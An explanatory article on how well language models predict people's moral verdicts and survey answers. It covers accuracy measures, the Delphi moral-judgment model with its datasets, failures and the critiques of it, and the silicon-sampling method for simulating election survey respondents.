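# How well language models predict human moral judgments and survey answers

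## What is being predicted and how accuracy is measured

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a large amount of human writing, much of which records what people approve of, resent, believe and vote for. Since about 2020, researchers have tested how well models can use this material to predict which acts people will call wrong and how they will answer survey questions. An early and much-disputed system was Delphi, a model trained on people's judgments of everyday acts. Other researchers have worked on silicon sampling, in which they have a model answer survey questions in the role of described respondents and treat the answers as a sample.

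Language models are attractive for predicting survey answers partly because they can fill in a questionnaire in minutes, while a survey can take months. People disagree about the philosophical question of whether a program that predicts moral opinion well shows any normative competence, the ability to recognise and judge by the reasons that bear on what ought to be done. Both the practical value and the philosophical question depend on what a given test measured, and tests that all report "accuracy" have measured quite different things.

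### How a model gives an answer

Given some text, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary, a word or piece of a word, comes next. To ask it a survey question, a researcher writes out the question with lettered options, stops where the answer letter should come, and reads off the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. Suppose they are 0.40, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04. The remaining 0.20 is for other continuations, such as a word that begins a sentence. Dividing each probability by their sum, 0.80, gives a distribution of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) applied this procedure to 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls in the United States, and scored refusals to answer separately.

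Whether such percentages resemble those of real people depends heavily on how the developers trained the model. In a long first phase, called pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and forum threads. The result is a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares it to an author who has to model the characters in a story. A base model will continue an interview with a retired farmer or a student activist in whatever voice the text so far suggests. Developers then train it further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones. This produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind that most of the public uses.

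Instruction tuning makes a model's answers much less varied. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it returned 42 in 78% of calls. Told to pick A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it picked A in all 200 calls, though it gave the correct percentages when asked to write the distribution down. The model also described real opinions more accurately than it sampled them. On 100 Pew questions, the researchers had it answer once for each of 100 personas (descriptions of respondents placed in the prompt) and added up the replies. The result was 0.46 away from the human distribution, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 a complete mismatch. Asking the model once for the percentages, without personas, reduced the distance to 0.22.

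Base models do better than their instruction-tuned versions at answering in the role of respondents but worse at stating the percentages, at least among the models small and open enough to compare. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested three such pairs in *Emulate or Estimate?*, using 59 economic questions from a Pew poll. When the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models answered as respondents, the distance from the human distribution was 0.274 for the base model and 0.427 for the tuned one. When they stated the percentages, it was 0.223 for the base model and 0.185 for the tuned one.

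Using *SimBench*, a benchmark that combines 20 datasets of human answers, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found that instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where people largely agree and worsened them where opinion is most divided. So a claim that "language models" do or do not match public opinion means little unless we know which kind of model the researchers used and how they asked it.

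### Averages, spreads and individuals

A researcher may want a model to predict a population's average answer, the spread of answers within a group, or a particular person's answer. If half the people in a town rate a proposal 1 out of 5, the other half rate it 5, and a model predicts 3 for everyone, it gets the average right but predicts no variation and gets every individual answer wrong.

Predicting each person's answer and reproducing the distribution of answers across a population can conflict, even for a model that makes the best use of its information. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question, and a model has no information about who they are. If it answers yes for everyone, it is right about 60% of individuals but predicts a unanimous population. If it answers yes at random 60% of the time, it reproduces the split but is right about only 52% of individuals (0.6 × 0.6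 + 0.4 × 0.4). Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), who simulated 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, similarly warn that a simulation can predict each person's answers well and still understate how much people differ and overstate how strongly their attitudes are correlated.

Individual predictions are also harder to check because researchers need a real person's answers to compare with each simulated person's. *RADIUS* (2026), which proposes a common set of scores for simulated surveys, reports that such one-to-one records are rare and that researchers have tended to choose their scores ad hoc.

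### Predicted verdicts, own verdicts and what is right

A moral verdict is a judgment that an act is right, wrong or acceptable. People may express it as a label or a rating. Researchers can ask a model for its own verdict ("Is it wrong to read a partner's messages?") or for a predicted verdict, its estimate of what people would say ("What share of Americans would call it wrong?"). The two answers can differ a lot.

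*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) shows how much a model's answer can depend on the wording of the question. The study gave six models cases in which someone witnesses a crime, varying the crime's severity and the witness's closeness to the culprit. For each case, it asked whether reporting the crime is right, whether people report it, and whether the model itself would report it. When the culprit was the witness's best friend, burgling a house, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting was right but that people would not do it, citing loyalty. Across the cases, every model's median rate of "yes" was above 0.9 for the question about rightness and substantially lower for the question about what people do. The models' answers about what they themselves would do stayed close to their judgments of rightness.

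The middle question in that experiment is about what people would do, which can differ from what they would judge to be right. Many people would say you should report a friend but would then keep quiet themselves. The human check was also small (four annotators and 80 cases), so the experiment is better evidence that the answers differ than that the models predict conduct correctly.

None of these answers settles whether reporting the friend is right. Philosophers separate descriptive claims, which report how things are, from normative ones, which concern how one ought to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* explains that the word "morality" has both senses. *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, the 2021 paper on Delphi, illustrates the difference with the pair "people think abandoning babies is bad" and "abandoning babies is bad". It adds that social scientists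 also use "normative" for whatever most people in a population do, which has caused some confusion.

Delphi's developers classed it as descriptive. In reply, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that a system that gives ethical judgments is doing something normative, whatever its makers intend. It adds that conflicting verdicts are to be expected in a description of a population, but a system that has to deliver a judgment cannot simply leave the conflict unresolved.

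*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) states the principle that no valid argument leads from purely non-normative premises to a normative conclusion. One could try adding the premise that machines ought to reflect the preferences and values observed in people, but the paper rejects it, partly because research finds that most people cheat a little. Even a model that predicted every moral verdict perfectly would therefore only provide true statements about what people think. Anyone who used those predictions to draw conclusions about what is right would have to defend a further premise, for example that widely shared verdicts are good evidence about right and wrong.

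Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes forecasts from measurements. Many experts hold that economic growth, presidential approval and incumbency predict elections well. A forecaster can rely on these without talking to a single voter, but even an excellent forecast made this way doesn't measure anyone's opinion. Recht thinks that language models are very good at forecasting and that the academic dispute is about measurement.

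### The scores

**Correlation and mean absolute error.** Researchers who compare two lists of ratings usually report the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely the pairs of ratings fall on a straight line. For human ratings $x_i$ and model ratings $y_i$ with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

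The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between $x_i$ and $y_i$, in points on the rating scale. Suppose that people and a model both rate four acts on a scale where negative numbers mean wrong and positive numbers mean acceptable.

| Act | People | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Each model rating is half the human rating plus one, so the points lie exactly on a line and the correlation is 1. But the mean absolute error is 1.25 points, and the model rates the second of the four acts acceptable where people rate it wrong. Shifting all of a model's ratings by the same amount, or shrinking them towards each other in proportion, doesn't change the correlation, so a model that is too lenient across the board can still have a perfect one.

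With real data, correlation and mean absolute error can rank models differently. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, simulated respondents to a South Korean survey about COVID-19 claims and predicted how well each person told true claims from false ones. A model they trained on 74 of the respondents had the highest correlation with the real scores (0.37) and a mean absolute error of 0.61. Another model, given only five example respondents in its prompt, had a lower correlation (0.27) but a slightly smaller error (0.58).

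**Distances between distributions.** To score a predicted distribution of answers, researchers compare the share of people choosing each option with the share the model predicts. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between those shares. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. Jang and colleagues' figures of 0.46 and 0.22 are total variation distances. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, another common measure, also runs from 0 to 1.

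Neither measure accounts for the order of the options. Santurkar and colleagues give the example of a question that everyone answers with "a great deal". A model that puts all its probability on "a fair amount" and one that puts it all on "not at all" both have a total variation distance of 1 from the human answers. The researchers therefore use the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement of probability, in steps along the scale, needed to turn one distribution into the other. On a four-option scale, this distance is 1 for the first model and 3 for the second.

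In the divided town, where the model answers 3 for everybody, the total variation distance is 1 and the Wasserstein distance is 2, since every answer has to move two steps. A guess that spreads its probability evenly over the five options does better on both counts, at 0.6 and 0.8. Hu and colleagues build this comparison with an even guess into the SimBench score:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

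TVD is the total variation distance, $P$ the human distribution, $Q$ the model's prediction and $U$ the even guess. The benchmark averages the denominator over a whole dataset to avoid dividing by zero. A perfect prediction scores 100 and an even guess 0. The town's model would score about −67, even though its mean is exactly correct. The best of the benchmark's 45 models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8.

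How closely a model appears to match people can depend on the measure used. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) compares models with the World Values Survey. For Meta's Llama 3, it found a correlation of only 0.276 between two common measures of distance from the human answers. It also found that scoring each question separately overstates the match, since a model can come close on every question even though the relationships between its answers are less varied than those between people's answers.

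Individual accuracy is the share of answers that a model predicts exactly, and it is very hard to interpret on its own. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographic details of real respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and had them predict the answers to ten questions. The best model was right 58.9% of the time. A lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar details did equally well, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 62.2% from the same details. On the World Values Survey, the best model was right 27.7% of the time and the lookup table 38.8%. Yet the models' stated percentages for the American questions were very close to the real ones, with Jensen–Shannon divergences of 0.011 to 0.023. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to models that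 receive only a demographic description, and a model with richer information about a person may well do better.

People do not always repeat their own answers, so 100% accuracy is an unreasonable target for a model. **Normalised accuracy** is the share of a person's answers that the model matches, divided by the share that the person repeats when asked again. If a model matches 68% of someone's answers and the person repeats 80% of them two weeks later, the normalised accuracy is 68 / 80 = 85%.

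Normalised accuracy, which divides a model's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers, can exceed 100%. Someone who answers yes at random nine times in ten agrees with their own earlier answer 82% of the time, while a model that always answers yes agrees with them 90% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 110%. A bigger problem is that a method can score far above zero without using any information about the person. Park and colleagues' participants repeated 79.5% of their own General Social Survey answers after two weeks. Giving the sample's most common answer to every question matched 59.3% of their answers, for a normalised accuracy of 75%.

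## Delphi, a model trained on people's moral verdicts (2020–2025)

Three datasets from 2020, Scruples, Social Chemistry and ETHICS, contain large numbers of descriptions of acts, along with what people thought of them. In 2021 a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington combined them with two other datasets to train Delphi, a model that predicts moral verdicts. Anyone could type an act into a public website and read Delphi's verdict.

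### Who gave the verdicts

*Scruples* (2020) draws on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe something they have done and ask whether they were in the wrong. It contains 32,766 stories and 626,714 judgments by forum members, with a median of eight per story. The dataset records how many members gave each judgment, which shows how divided they were. It also has 10,000 pairs of briefly described acts, and annotators chose the less ethical act in each pair.

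For *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), crowdworkers read one-sentence situations from Reddit, the advice column Dear Abby and a collection of short stories, then wrote "rules of thumb" in their own words that judged an act, for example that running the blender at 5am is rude. The dataset has 292,000 rules about 104,000 situations, with labels for attributes such as legality and social pressure. One person could write several conflicting rules about the same situation, because the dataset was meant to describe people's expectations from different points of view.

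ETHICS, the dataset in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), covers justice, duty, virtue, utilitarianism and everyday moral common sense. Delphi's team used short scenarios from the common-sense part, each labeled for whether the act is acceptable. ETHICS excludes divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment by design. A model that does well on these scenarios can predict verdicts that few people dispute, which is much easier than predicting how a divided public will split.

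Delphi's team used only the paired acts from Scruples, so the verdicts that reached the model came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) found that, in the datasets that report such details, the workers overwhelmingly identified as white and American.

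### The Commonsense Norm Bank

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Delphi*, called the merged collection the Commonsense Norm Bank. For Moral Stories, one of the two additional datasets, crowdworkers wrote short stories with a moral and an immoral way of pursuing the same goal. For the other, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, they marked social media posts as offensive or lewd.

| Source | What people supplied | Examples in the Norm Bank |
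|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Rules of thumb about everyday situations | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | A moral and an immoral act for each story | 144,000 |
| Scruples | Choices between two acts | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Labels for offensive or lewd posts | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | Labels for short scenarios | 20,948 |

The roughly 1.7 million examples do not each represent a separate human judgment. The team produced 87% of them by rewriting Social Chemistry's 292,000 rules, making about five examples per rule. From a rule about changing plans for a good reason, they made one example with only the act, one with the act as a question, and two that added the original situation. They also reversed rules, so the model was given "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" as a statement to agree with and "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend" as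 one to reject. They varied grammar and punctuation, as in "eating pizza" and "ate pizza", to make the model less sensitive to wording.

The five datasets also recorded different kinds of answers, which the team had to convert. It turned a post saying that "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire women" into the act of saying so, and changed the annotators' label "offensive" to "bad". For ETHICS, Moral Stories and the social media posts, the team also chose the wording of the verdicts to fit each label.

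### Training and the three question formats

The team started from T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Three of its members had earlier helped train T5 further on a set of common-sense tests, producing a model called Unicorn, and Delphi is Unicorn after more training on the Norm Bank. The team chose Unicorn because moral verdicts often depend on knowing how the world works. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues give the example of asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the version of the study that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025. Seeing what is wrong with that request requires knowing about live wires. Unicorn's extra knowledge helped little, though. A version of Delphi that the team trained directly from T5 scored 93.3% on one of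 the main tests, against 93.5% for Delphi.

Training adjusts the model so that it gives a higher probability to the verdicts in the data. If $s_n$ is the description of a situation and $j_n$ the judgment that goes with it, then the usual method, as Talat and colleagues describe it, is to minimise

$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(j_n \mid s_n)$$

where $p(j_n \mid s_n)$ is the probability the model gives to that judgment. They point out that even a model that did this very well could at best reproduce the answers one would get by polling the people who supplied the data, at the time they supplied it.

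Delphi has three question formats. In the free-form format, a user enters an act or a question about one, and Delphi returns a label (good, bad, or discretionary, meaning up to the person) with a short phrase such as "it's rude". In the yes/no format, the user enters a moral statement. Delphi returned "No, we should" for "we should not pay women and men equally". In the third format, Delphi picks the more acceptable of two acts. It rated stabbing someone with a cheeseburger as more acceptable than stabbing someone over a cheeseburger.

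The team put much of its effort into getting Delphi to respond to details. These examples are from its papers:

| Act | Verdict | Act with a changed detail | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a bear to save a child | It's okay | Killing a bear to please a child | It's wrong |
| Ignoring a phone call from my friend | It's rude | Ignoring a phone call from my friend with whom I just had a fight | It's ok |
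| Mowing the lawn late at night | It's rude | Mowing at the same hour with no neighbours for miles | It's okay |

A system that only looked for words like "killing" would fail on the first pair, where the acts differ in a single verb.

### Accuracy against GPT-3 and GPT-4

The team compared Delphi with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had no special training on moral verdicts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that the 2021 preprint reported on Norm Bank examples the team had kept out of training.

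| Test | Delphi | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, 30 examples | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form: good, discretionary or bad | 80.4 | 41.7 | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| Free-form: bad or not bad | 94.5 | 52.3 | 68.9 | 66.1 |
| Yes/no | 98.0 | 68.1 | 82.2 | 50.0 |
| Comparing two acts | 77.8 | 55.0 | 52.6 | 51.8 |
| Free-form phrases, as rated by people | 92.1 | – | 83.9 | – |

Given no examples, GPT-3 scored 52.3% on the second test, while calling every act "not bad" would have scored 66.1%. The team got GPT-3's answers by attaching a description of each label to the act and choosing the label that made the whole text most probable to GPT-3. The low score probably reflects this method more than what GPT-3 had learned of people's moral opinions.

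Crowdworkers found 92.1% of Delphi's phrases plausible, about eight percentage points more than the 83.9% for GPT-3 given 30 examples. The 2021 abstract instead compares Delphi's 92.1% with 52.3% for GPT-3, which is the accuracy of GPT-3's labels on a different test.

The 2025 paper gives scores of 92.8% for Delphi, 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4, with no examples given to either GPT model. The Delphi and GPT-3 scores seem to come from different measures. In the results table of *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, a revised version of the preprint, people rated 91.2% of Delphi's free-form phrases and 94.3% of its yes/no answers as correct, which averages to 92.8%. GPT-3's 60.2% is the average of its label accuracies, 52.3% and 68.1%. The same average for Delphi's labels would be about 95.8%. Delphi did better than GPT-3 on every measure, but the size of its lead depends a lot on the measure.

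A smaller version of Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy after training on only 0.1% of the Norm Bank, about 1,400 examples, and 93.2% after training on all of it. T5 may have already learned many everyday moral opinions from its original training text, and may have needed the examples mainly to learn what kind of answer to give.

Held-out examples come from the same datasets as the training examples, so the team also wrote 259 harder situations with added or altered context. Delphi scored 88.7% on these, compared with 75.4% for GPT-3 given three examples and 72.6% given 30. When a new detail changed people's verdicts, Delphi's verdicts always shifted in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases by the same amount.

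Another test used 2,160 tricky questions from crowdworkers and from the website's logs before its public release. Delphi's labels matched the answer key 84.3% of the time, compared with 55.6% for GPT-3 given 30 examples. But the team made the key by running Delphi, keeping the phrases that crowdworkers accepted and correcting the others by hand, which favours Delphi, particularly where more than one verdict is reasonable. The gap was much smaller when people rated the phrases directly, with Delphi at 80.6% and GPT-3 at 75.8%.

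The team also trained Delphi further on the other parts of ETHICS, to test whether its earlier training carried over to particular moral theories. With only 100 training examples for each part, Delphi scored 49.6% on the questions about duty, compared with 24.7% for Unicorn. With the full training set, Delphi scored 84.9% and plain T5 85.4%, so the Norm Bank helped mainly when other data were scarce.

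All of these comparisons are with models from 2020 to 2023, and they are no guide to what general-purpose models can do now.

### Bias against social groups

A model that learns from people's verdicts can also learn their prejudices. To measure this, the team combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, producing 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted any disagreement by Delphi as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall. The rate was 6.07% for groups defined by wealth or class, 2.96% for people from particular continents, and zero for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation.

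When the team added the word "should", as in "poor people should have the right to own property", disagreement fell to 0.2%. Delphi may have read the original sentences partly as claims about how the world treats poor people, which are often false. Misunderstanding may also explain some of the other errors, and the team acknowledges that it could not separate such errors from bias.

The low error rate is weak evidence that Delphi was fair in ordinary use, because the test consists of formal statements about rights. In the public's questions, the team found errors on subjects such as "black people walking towards you at night". The team took 78,131 queries from the website, many of them about gender, race, religion or nationality, and had at least three annotators check Delphi's answer to each. Training on the corrected answers produced Delphi+, which disagreed with 0.68% of the rights statements,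 or 0.14% when they were worded with "should". For religious groups, however, the error rate rose from 0.22% to 0.44%. Accuracy on the Norm Bank stayed about the same.

Delphi's knowledge of other cultures was patchy. It labelled greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, which the team considered correct. But it also labelled eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean. The Norm Bank contains mainly American verdicts, so Delphi could only have learned about foreign customs from the general text T5 was trained on.

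### Inconsistent answers and the public website

The website had received more than four million queries by the time of the revised preprint. Reporters and other visitors soon found answers that hardly anyone would give. In coverage that Talat and colleagues cite, the technology site TechRadar reported that Delphi had justified sacrificing colonists to make a biological weapon if doing so created jobs.

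*Can Machines Learn Morality?* describes similar failures. Delphi's verdict on practising drums was "okay" at 12:00pm and 12:15pm but "rude" at 12:30pm. Torturing a cat in secret was "cruel", but torturing it when others don't see was "okay". Killing a bear was "wrong", as was killing a cute bear, but the verdict changed for an ugly bear. Performing genocide was "wrong" unless it created jobs.

The method that works well on the bear and the child fails badly on the last example. Delphi had learned that an added purpose often changes a verdict, and creating jobs usually appears alongside acts that people approve of. Nothing in the system weighs the jobs against the deaths or checks a new answer against earlier ones. The two parts of a single answer could also conflict. In the 2021 preprint, Delphi's label for stealing money out of boredom is "bad", but its phrase is "it's okay".

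A model can have high average accuracy and still make errors like these because such cases are rare in the test data. The Norm Bank is mostly about everyday life and contains few questions about genocide, but visitors to the website sought out such cases.

### Adding explicit rules

The 2025 paper describes Delphi-Hybrid, which combines Delphi's verdicts with moral rules. It first splits an act such as "shooting a bear to save your child" into "shooting a bear" and "save your child", and uses GPT-3 to paraphrase the whole. Delphi judges the original, the parts and the paraphrases. Another model, COMET, generates likely causes and effects of the act, and the system searches these for words connected with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". The team chose these rules to show that the method works and says that others could replace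 them.

Each verdict then has the value −1 (bad), 0 (neutral) or 1 (good), and some of them contradict each other. The system decides which to keep by solving

$$\max\ \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{(i,j)\in E} x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{ij} \le 2 - x_i - x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the system keeps verdict $i$ and 0 if it drops it, $w_i$ is the weight of that verdict, and $E$ is the set of contradictory pairs. $x_{ij}$ is also 0 or 1, and the constraint forces it to 0 when the system keeps both $i$ and $j$. The system therefore gains points for keeping verdicts and for resolving contradictions. Delphi's verdicts on the original act and its paraphrases have a weight of 3. Its verdicts on the parts of the act have a weight of 1, as do the rules.

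Suppose that Delphi's verdict on an act is neutral, but its verdicts on two paraphrases are bad and two rules also make the act bad. Keeping all five verdicts scores 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 11. Dropping the neutral verdict loses 3 points but gains 4 by resolving four contradictions, for a maximum score of 12. A majority vote among the remaining verdicts then makes the act bad. In the published example, "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi's neutral verdict on the original wording is dropped in favor of the others in much the same way.

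Jiang and colleagues report that the hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on morally charged questions from the website and 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. The hybrid also lets researchers trace which rule or verdict led to an answer. The gain is modest for such a complex system, and the rules depend on keyword matching and another model's guesses about consequences. People would still have to choose the rules and their weights.

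### The critique by Talat and colleagues and the team's response

In a 2022 paper that developed from *A Word on Machine Ethics*, the 2021 reply to Delphi, Talat and colleagues criticised the whole project of producing moral verdicts from text. They call such models "unsafe at any accuracy", so better test scores would not answer their objections.

One objection is that Delphi judges short phrases rather than full situations. "Stealing money if you are bored" leaves out who is stealing from whom, and "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger" could mean that the cheeseburger is the weapon or that the victim is holding it. Talat and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. Delphi's results on altered situations show that it can often use the details it is given, but they don't answer the objection about missing details,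 because Delphi returns a verdict however little information it has. The 2021 preprint suggested that a machine might ask clarifying questions before judging, and the revised version lists going beyond short snippets as an open problem.

Another objection is that many of Delphi's answers are not moral verdicts. It labelled drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", which is a fact about health. It said "you shouldn't" about coffee for both pregnant women, a medical matter, and Mormons, a religious one. It called cleaning a toilet with a national flag "indefensible", which Talat and colleagues regard as a political position. The 2025 paper responds, in effect, that researchers in moral psychology have found no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions, so the Norm Bank includes both. This is a reasonable defence of including, say, wearing a bright orange shirt to a funeral,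 but it doesn't cover the soy milk example, which still appears among the paper's sample predictions. A score on the Norm Bank therefore partly measures knowledge of etiquette and practical good sense.

The most important disagreement is about whether a model that describes moral judgments also prescribes them. Talat and colleagues repeat the earlier reply's argument that a machine that gives moral judgments is prescribing, even if its makers don't intend it to. They argue that someone who only wanted to describe opinion would report what a population thinks and check the results against surveys and other established methods. They add that the 2021 preprint referred to Delphi reasoning about equity and to teaching machines with a "moral textbook", which a descriptive model would not need.

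In the revised preprint, the team replied by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, which reports moral opinions in many countries without endorsing them. The team argued that Delphi's outputs can be read the same way, and that treating them as binding would require further arguments that the team does not make. It also acknowledged that people may treat such a system as a moral authority, and warned against using it for advice.

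The comparison with the World Values Survey is only partly convincing, because the survey reports what share of people in each country gave each answer, while Delphi returns "it's wrong" with no indication of whose opinion this is or how many people disagree. Delphi could have returned an estimate such as "most American crowdworkers would call this wrong", which would clearly be a predicted verdict. The team lists distributions of moral opinion as future work. Its attempts to reduce bias also complicate the claim to be purely descriptive. If some people are prejudiced against the homeless, an accurate description of opinion will include that prejudice, and removing it means applying a standard other than people's opinions. The team accepts this and describes its aims as primarily descriptive, with some allowance for counteracting social bias.

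Talat and colleagues also object to averaging people's moral judgments. Averaging many guesses of an ox's weight works because someone can check the weight, but they consider morality a different sort of question. They note that majorities in parts of Europe hold anti-Roma views. Past majorities accepted slavery, and later generations changed their minds through argument and dissent, in which a model cannot take part. Delphi's team answered that conflicting judgments can be a sound starting point for ethics, as conflicting measurements are in science. They appealed to the philosopher John Rawls's method of adjusting judgments and principles to each other, but acknowledged that Delphi does not resolve conflicts in the way that such theories require. Their reply therefore supports collecting conflicting verdicts as material for ethical thinking, but it does not show that Delphi's own verdicts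 result from such thinking.

Talat and colleagues point out that a crowdworker can be held responsible for a judgment, but nobody in particular is responsible for a new verdict that a model assembles from thousands of judgments. The Delphi team says that people should decide whether and how to use such verdicts, and that governments should regulate AI to prevent misuse.

Talat and colleagues had complained that computer scientists were working on ethics almost alone, and a philosopher, Regina Rini, is a co-author of the later versions of the Delphi paper. In the 2021 preprint, Jiang and colleagues claimed to represent diverse judgments regardless of age, gender or background, but in 2025 they wrote that the data came mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. They also set aside the format for comparing two acts. They now describe Delphi as a system that predicts the moral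 judgments of American participants, and say it is not ready to guide people's everyday decisions. They still hope that machines could learn moral universals, and cite research on moral agreement across cultures in support.

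## Language models answering as survey respondents (2022–2026)

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) introduced silicon sampling and tested it on American politics with GPT-3. In this method, the researcher specifies whose opinion a general-purpose model should predict, usually with a persona based on a real survey respondent. Delphi, by contrast, returned one verdict for everybody without indicating whose opinion it was.

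Language models pick up prejudices from their training text, and most researchers had treated this bias as a single property that developers should reduce. Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3 contains many biases, some for and some against the same groups, because many kinds of people wrote its training text. If so, a suitable prompt could bring out the opinions of one kind of person at a time. They introduced the term algorithmic fidelity for how closely the links between groups, attitudes and contexts in a model's answers match those among real people.

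### The procedure

The real respondents for the 2016 presidential election came from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters.

1. Take one respondent's race, gender, age, state, party, position between liberal and conservative, interest in politics, church attendance, feelings about the American flag, and whether they discuss politics with family and friends.
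2. Write these as a first-person backstory, in which the speaker might be a white man of 54 from Ohio, a conservative and a strong Republican who goes to church every week.
3. End the text with "In 2016, I voted for" and read off the probabilities that GPT-3 gives to Donald Trump's name and Hillary Clinton's.
4. Repeat this for every respondent and compare the results with the votes that people reported in the survey.

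The backstories have to come from a representative survey because the people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of voters. If $V$ is a vote and $B$ a backstory, then

$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B)$$

where $P(B)$ is the share of the population that the backstory describes. Suppose that 40% of young people and 60% of old people vote Republican, and that half of all voters are young. The Republican share is 50%. A model that learned both percentages correctly, but from text of which young people wrote 80%, would put the share at 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44%. If it answers for equal numbers of young and old respondents instead, the estimate returns to 50%.

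This corrects the mix of people but not errors in what the model has learned about each group. If the model's figure for old people were wrong, the estimate would still be wrong.

### Four criteria for algorithmic fidelity

Argyle and colleagues proposed that a model should meet four criteria before social scientists rely on it.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Social science Turing test | People cannot tell the model's answers from human ones |
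| Backward continuity | People who read an answer can infer traits from the backstory behind it |
| Forward continuity | The answer follows naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content |
| Pattern correspondence | The answers show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data |

"Out of One, Many" (Argyle et al., 2023) sets no numerical thresholds for deciding whether a model simulates survey respondents well enough, because suitable statistics vary between kinds of data. It recommends looking for repeated support across surveys, measures and groups, so two researchers could look at the same results and disagree about whether a model passes.

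To test the first two criteria, the team used an earlier survey in which people had listed four words to describe Republicans and four to describe Democrats. GPT-3 wrote its own lists from the respondents' backstories, and 2,873 people judged the combined set of 7,675 texts. They thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 59.5% of the human lists and 52.2% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% expected by chance.

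To test pattern correspondence, the team gave GPT-3 a respondent's answers to 11 ANES questions in the form of an interview and had it predict the twelfth. They measured how strongly each pair of answers was associated using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The values for GPT-3 differed from the human ones by 0.026 on average. But 11 of the 12 answers in each interview were real, so the task was much easier than simulating a whole questionnaire.

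### Simulated votes in three elections

The vote experiment covered the elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. The table gives the Republican candidate's share of the two-party vote.

| Election | GPT-3 | ANES respondents | Tetrachoric correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 (Romney) | 39.1% | 40.4% | 0.90 |
| 2016 (Trump) | 43.2% | 47.7% | 0.92 |
| 2020 (Trump) | 47.2% | 41.2% | 0.94 |

The last column gives the tetrachoric correlation between the simulated votes and the real respondents' votes. This measure assumes that each yes-or-no answer depends on whether a position on an underlying continuous scale passes a threshold, and it estimates the correlation between the two scales. The values look higher than the percentage of matching votes would. When both sets of votes divide evenly, a correlation of 0.90 means that about 86% of the votes match.

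GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so the model can't have seen the 2020 result. It matched individual voters better for 2020 than for the other two years, which is good evidence that it had learned something general about American voters, but its estimate of Trump's overall share was the least accurate of the three. Trump's share among ANES respondents fell by 6.5 points between 2016 and 2020, while his share among the simulated respondents rose by 4 points. The 2020 backstories also lacked respondents' state and feelings about the flag, which were not yet available.

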